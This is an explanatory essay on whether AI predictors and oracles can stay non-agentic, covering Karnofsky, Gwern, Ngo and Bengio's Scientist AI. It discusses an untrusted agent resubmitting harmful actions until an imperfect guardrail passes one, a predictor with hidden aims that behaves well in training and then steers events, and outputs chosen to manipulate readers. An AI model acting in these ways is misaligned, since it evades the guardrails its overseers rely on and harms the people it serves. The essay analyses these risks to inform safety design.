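A program that selects its explanations by score can also cause harm. Yudkowsky quotes a commenter's example: a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction was accurate. This objection applies to programs that select a report for its effect on the reader, but Google Maps, as Karnofsky describes it, scores the routes and then displays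 them in a standard way.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether people could understand a powerful predictor's output. When Karnofsky suggested using AIXI's predictions without letting it act, Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future sensory inputs, using internal models that people may be unable to interpret. Karnofsky answered that programmers have often built readable displays for software that works in unfamiliar ways.

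### The pressure to build agents

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even a workable tool would lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. If a person's approval takes half the time of each financial trade, infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading. People can also introduce mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, including clicks on the wrong square.

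Events have mostly supported this part of the argument, since companies now sell language models as agents that write software and operate computers. Yudkowsky had also noted that much ordinary software, such as a car's stability control, already acts without human approval.

Gwern's other argument is that agency improves prediction. A learning system can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on each question and which part of the input to examine. Each of these is a decision problem, and solving it well can greatly reduce the data the system needs. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a battery fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing at random temperatures takes on the order of 1,000 tests, but only ten are needed if the engineer always tests the midpoint between the highest known safe temperature and the lowest known failure.

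A predictor that learns only from records of skilled people may also have large gaps, because skilled people avoid the worst mistakes. An agent can try the actions they avoid and see what happens. Consistent with this, Sommer and Schilling's robot planner succeeded more often after they added its own attempts to the predictor's training data.

Gwern adds that an agent can never be worse than a tool, because it can always choose to only answer questions. That assumes the agent learns when its extra options help. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, adding search to a robot controller made it worse on 16 of 17 tasks.

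The argument is also weaker as evidence that predictors will pursue goals in the outside world. A network that chooses which part of an image to examine makes a decision, but the decision affects only the accuracy of its answer. People can also run the experiments a predictor recommends, as Karnofsky proposed. Gwern replies that no sharp boundary separates a program from its environment. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that its advice changes the traffic.

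### Whether the danger lies in the plan

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, argues that who carries out a plan matters less than people think. If all possible plans for curing cancer were ranked by their chance of working, most of those near the top would involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any goal. Most ways of acquiring them would conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and a plan has to meet many extra conditions to respect them. The argument is about the plans themselves, so it would apply equally to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions.

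Having people read the oracle's plans and reject the harmful ones may not work, for two reasons raised in the dialogue. People may not recognise harmful plans, and they may have to read a great many plans before finding a good one. Suppose one working plan in 1,000 is acceptable and the rest are harmful. By the formulas in earlier sections, a perfect reviewer would have to read 1,000 working plans for a 63% chance of seeing an acceptable one. If a reviewer approves 90% of acceptable plans and 1% of harmful ones, about 92% of the approved plans will be harmful.

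The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and the dialogue gives no estimate. Acceptable plans also make up a different share of the plans a planner would propose than of all working plans. For example, a generator trained on the work of medical researchers will mostly suggest drug candidates and clinical trials. The concern is more serious if the search has to go far beyond such proposals, or if training has rewarded the generator for plans that fool the evaluator.

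Richard Ngo, whose debates with Yudkowsky prompted the dialogue, replied by replacing curing cancer with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann Hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, where programs find winning moves without acquiring any resources, but Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Since the argument has the same form for every task, something other than its form must determine which tasks are dangerous.

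One commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. By that standard, solving the Riemann Hypothesis is fairly safe despite its difficulty. Ngo agreed in general but asked why tasks should become dangerous at one level of difficulty rather than another. Another commenter objected that even chess is unsafe with a powerful enough optimiser, which might drug its grandmaster opponent. Ngo replied that the useful question is whether some AI that people can build would do the task safely.

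The computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis described earlier is only partial evidence on this point. People could verify it without trusting Claude, which helped find it. But Claude can work as an agent, and an expert guided the search, so the proof doesn't show whether a system that couldn't act would have been enough.

### Plans too long to write down

Another comment on the dialogue argues that an oracle often can't state its whole plan in advance. In chess, a complete plan has to include an answer to everything the opponent might do. With 30 possible replies at each of 40 moves, there are about 10^59 (30^40) lines of play, so the player has to consult the oracle again after every move, as in model-predictive control. Scientific research may be even harder to plan in advance, because a surprising result can force researchers to rethink their concepts.

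The commenter concludes that an oracle can respond to a hard enough task in only a few ways. If it finds no plan, or runs out of time or memory, it is useless. If its plan involves running another reasoning system, people have to make sure that system is safe. If it gives one instruction at a time and waits for new observations, people have to trust the oracle itself, because they can't see where the instructions lead.

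Others doubted that chess requires this. They discussed whether a perfect book of ordinary length could help a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, by steering the game into positions with predictable replies. If the book had a 98% chance of anticipating each of Carlsen's replies, it would cover a whole 40-move game 45% of the time. At 90% per reply, that falls to 1.5%. Carlsen could also deliberately play something unusual.

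The argument is therefore strongest for tasks with an opponent or a long series of surprises. It is weaker for tasks like writing a bus timetable or a mathematical proof, which can be written out in full before anyone uses it. The commenter also acknowledged that fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

When a player follows an oracle's advice at every move, the player and the oracle together act as an agent. Whether the oracle is itself an agent depends on how it selects its answers. Suppose a player always does the opposite of what a program recommends. A program that selected advice for its effect on this player would recommend bad moves. An ordinary chess program would keep recommending good ones, because it evaluates each move as if it will be played. A pure outcome predictor would recommend nothing, and its forecast for each move would stay the same whatever the player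 intended to do.

### What a search of a learned model returns

Adding search to a predictor may also produce a poor agent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, once observed that with enough data and computation, systems that searched a learned model did worse than systems that learned a policy directly. Shah tentatively suggested that learned models predict well only for situations and actions like those in their training data, so a search would return either a familiar action or a nonsensical one that looked good only because of a prediction error. Shah added that search can do much better with an accurate model.

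Some later results fit this description closely, such as H-JEPA's over-optimised plans and TD-MPC2's failures after training on recordings alone.

Other results show that search can find plans that are new and still work. MuZero learned its own model of Go and became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, which used the real rules. V-JEPA 2 planned movements for real robot arms in laboratories absent from its training data. Both systems can combine familiar steps into new sequences, and MuZero also keeps collecting data on the moves its search selects. Shah's warning still applies when a search moves far from the training data and nothing corrects the predictor's errors there.

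Search now has mixed results compared with learned policies. Chang and colleagues' improved search system did much better than the same system without search on the hardest humanoid tasks, but slightly worse on a standard set of control problems.

### A predictor designed to have no goals

Yoshua Bengio leads a project to build a powerful predictor that isn't an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. The design tries to block two ways a predictor might acquire goals.

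A model can pick up goals by imitating people. Scientist AI's training data therefore separate facts from things people have said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The data would record that the company made the statement on a certain date, and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether the product is safe. The Predictor should then treat people's stated goals as evidence to explain, whereas a language model asked what an expert would say imitates the expert.

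A model can also acquire goals if training rewards the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring consequence-invariance, which means that a prediction's consequences may not affect how the current version is trained or which version the developers keep. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of publishing its own answers.

Their main theorem limits the chance that training will produce a dangerous Predictor anyway. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with safety checks, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. The bound is

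P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

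They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, R could be far larger. If a single misconception could cause all 10,000 errors, and one predictor in 1,000 had it, R would be at least about one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

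Another objection is that training might produce a network with hidden aims that answers honestly until lying would serve them. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would also need a rare pattern of coordinated errors, and that the design makes the system state its reasoning in sentences people can inspect. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words.

### What happens when a program acts on the answers

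Bengio and colleagues make a larger concession, that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't. The system also includes what they call the scaffold, a program that determines what the Predictor is asked and how its answers are used, and that may also call an ordinary AI agent. They leave the safety of agentic scaffolds outside the paper's scope. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agentic scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences of such actions, so the scaffold acts as the generator.

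A guardrail can block an action if the Predictor estimates that the action would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with doing nothing. Smaller increases can still add up. If the chance of harm starts at one in 10,000 and an agent takes 1,000 actions that each add 0.01 to the log-odds, the total increase of 10 raises the chance of harm to about 69%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a total risk budget that a system could divide among its actions.

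Like other imperfect verifiers, a guardrail is also more likely to let a harmful action through the more of them an agent submits. If it wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an untrusted agent that submits 1,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting how often an agent can try again after a rejection would reduce this risk.

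Scientist AI was still at an early stage in late 2026. The paper sets requirements for separating facts from statements but gives no finished algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. It has also received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

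### Predictions that change the outcome

A published forecast can affect the event it predicts, even if the forecaster never recommends anything. Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is low, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails 2% of the time. If it is high, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails 99% of the time. Either 2% or 99% would therefore be a correct forecast.

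A correct forecast p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 for the 2% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. If training rewarded forecasts for their accuracy after publication, it would favour the one that ruins the bank. A more capable system might find other ways to make its task easier, such as blocking the camera whose images it has to predict.

Training a predictor on fixed records doesn't give it an incentive to steer events, because its forecasts can't change what has already happened. A forecast that was less accurate now in order to make later events more predictable would count as an error. That incentive arises when developers reward a system for how its own published forecasts turn out, for example by keeping whichever version is most accurate in live use. Bengio and colleagues allow later versions to train on new events as ordinary records. No version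 is then rewarded for causing those events, though repeated retraining could still settle on a self-fulfilling forecast.

Some people worry that a sufficiently general predictor could develop the aim of being accurate, behave normally during training and start steering events once in use. Critics reply that good performance in training is just as compatible with any other strange behaviour after training, such as crashing. They also argue that early, clumsy attempts at steering would reduce accuracy, so training would remove them. Neither argument shows how likely training is to produce such a system.

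Even without any tendency to steer events, a predictor has to give some answer about the bank. Bengio and colleagues look for a forecast q that stays correct after publication:

q = P(event | do(publish q)).

For the bank, both 2% and 99% satisfy this equation. If several forecasts do, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. Sometimes no forecast satisfies it. For example, if a high forecast of a traffic jam keeps drivers at home and a low one brings them out, publishing any forecast makes it wrong. The scaffold can then publish the forecast that comes closest.

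A counterfactual oracle avoids the problem by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer. One way to train it is to hide a random 1% of its answers and score only those. Answers that people read never affect the score, so training doesn't reward the oracle for influencing its readers. Randomised decision markets use a similar method to stop forecasters from profiting by influencing decisions.

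Training must also score each answer only on its own question, or it could reward answers that make later questions easier. The method doesn't prevent influence by other routes, such as tampering with the computer that runs the oracle.

The forecast's main drawback for planning is that it describes a world in which nobody acted on it. Users can get around this by describing an action in the question and asking what would follow. One commenter noted that if users list possible actions, ask for the value of each and carry out the best, they and the oracle together become an expected-utility maximiser. This is the generate, predict, score and select procedure from the first section, with people doing the steps that the oracle lacks.

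### Five questions for a given predictor

How close a predictor is to being a capable agent depends largely on the answers to five questions, which the table gives for four familiar kinds of predictor.

| Question | Weather model | Event forecaster | Chess rulebook | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it accept arbitrary plans? | No, mainly the state of the atmosphere | Any plan that fits in a question | Any legal sequence of moves | Any plan in words or code |
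| Who generates the plans? | The user or another program | The user or another model | A search program | The model itself, if asked |
| How rare are good plans? | Depends on the decision | Very rare for ambitious policies | Rare among long sequences of moves | Depends on the task |
| How fast is feedback? | Hours to days | Often months or years | Immediate in simulation | Seconds for code, years for a policy |
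| What does a query cost? | Seconds to hours of computing | Usually little | Almost nothing | Usually little |

**A weather model** usually has no input for human actions, and many decisions don't require one. The weather is the same whichever route a ship takes, so one forecast can help score thousands of routes. The planner also needs a model of how wind and waves affect the ship, and a program to propose routes. Planning cloud seeding, which affects the weather, would require adding its effects to the weather model and checking that the model predicts them accurately.

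**An event forecaster** seems closer to an agent, because a language model could write 1,000 policy proposals in an afternoon and the forecaster could then score each one. But the forecaster may predict what usually accompanies a policy instead of what the policy would cause. The highest-ranked proposal would also probably be overrated. If all 1,000 were equally good and the forecasts had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the top forecast would be about 16 points too high. It might take years to find out whether the chosen policy worked, so replanning would help little.

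A chess rulebook is very close to a capable player for anyone with enough computing power, even though it contains no goals or advice. Its predictions are exact and take very little computation, so a program can learn to play well from millions of simulated games, as AlphaZero did. The resulting player can only choose chess moves, so a predictor that is close to a capable agent isn't necessarily close to a dangerous one.

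**A large language model** is the closest of the four to a general agent. It can propose plans, predict their results and judge them, and a short program can carry out what it writes. Even training on text prediction alone can produce some of this behaviour. Gwern thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early large language model trained this way, turned out to be able to imitate agents.

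The resulting agent's capability still varies by task. In the earlier software-repair experiment, GPT-5.4 nano fixed most of the problems but almost never solved the hardest fifth. The same model can be a tool or part of an agent, depending on how it is used. If an engineer reads its proposed repair and decides whether to install it, the model is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. If a program installs the repair, runs the tests and asks for another attempt when they fail, the model and the program together are an agent.
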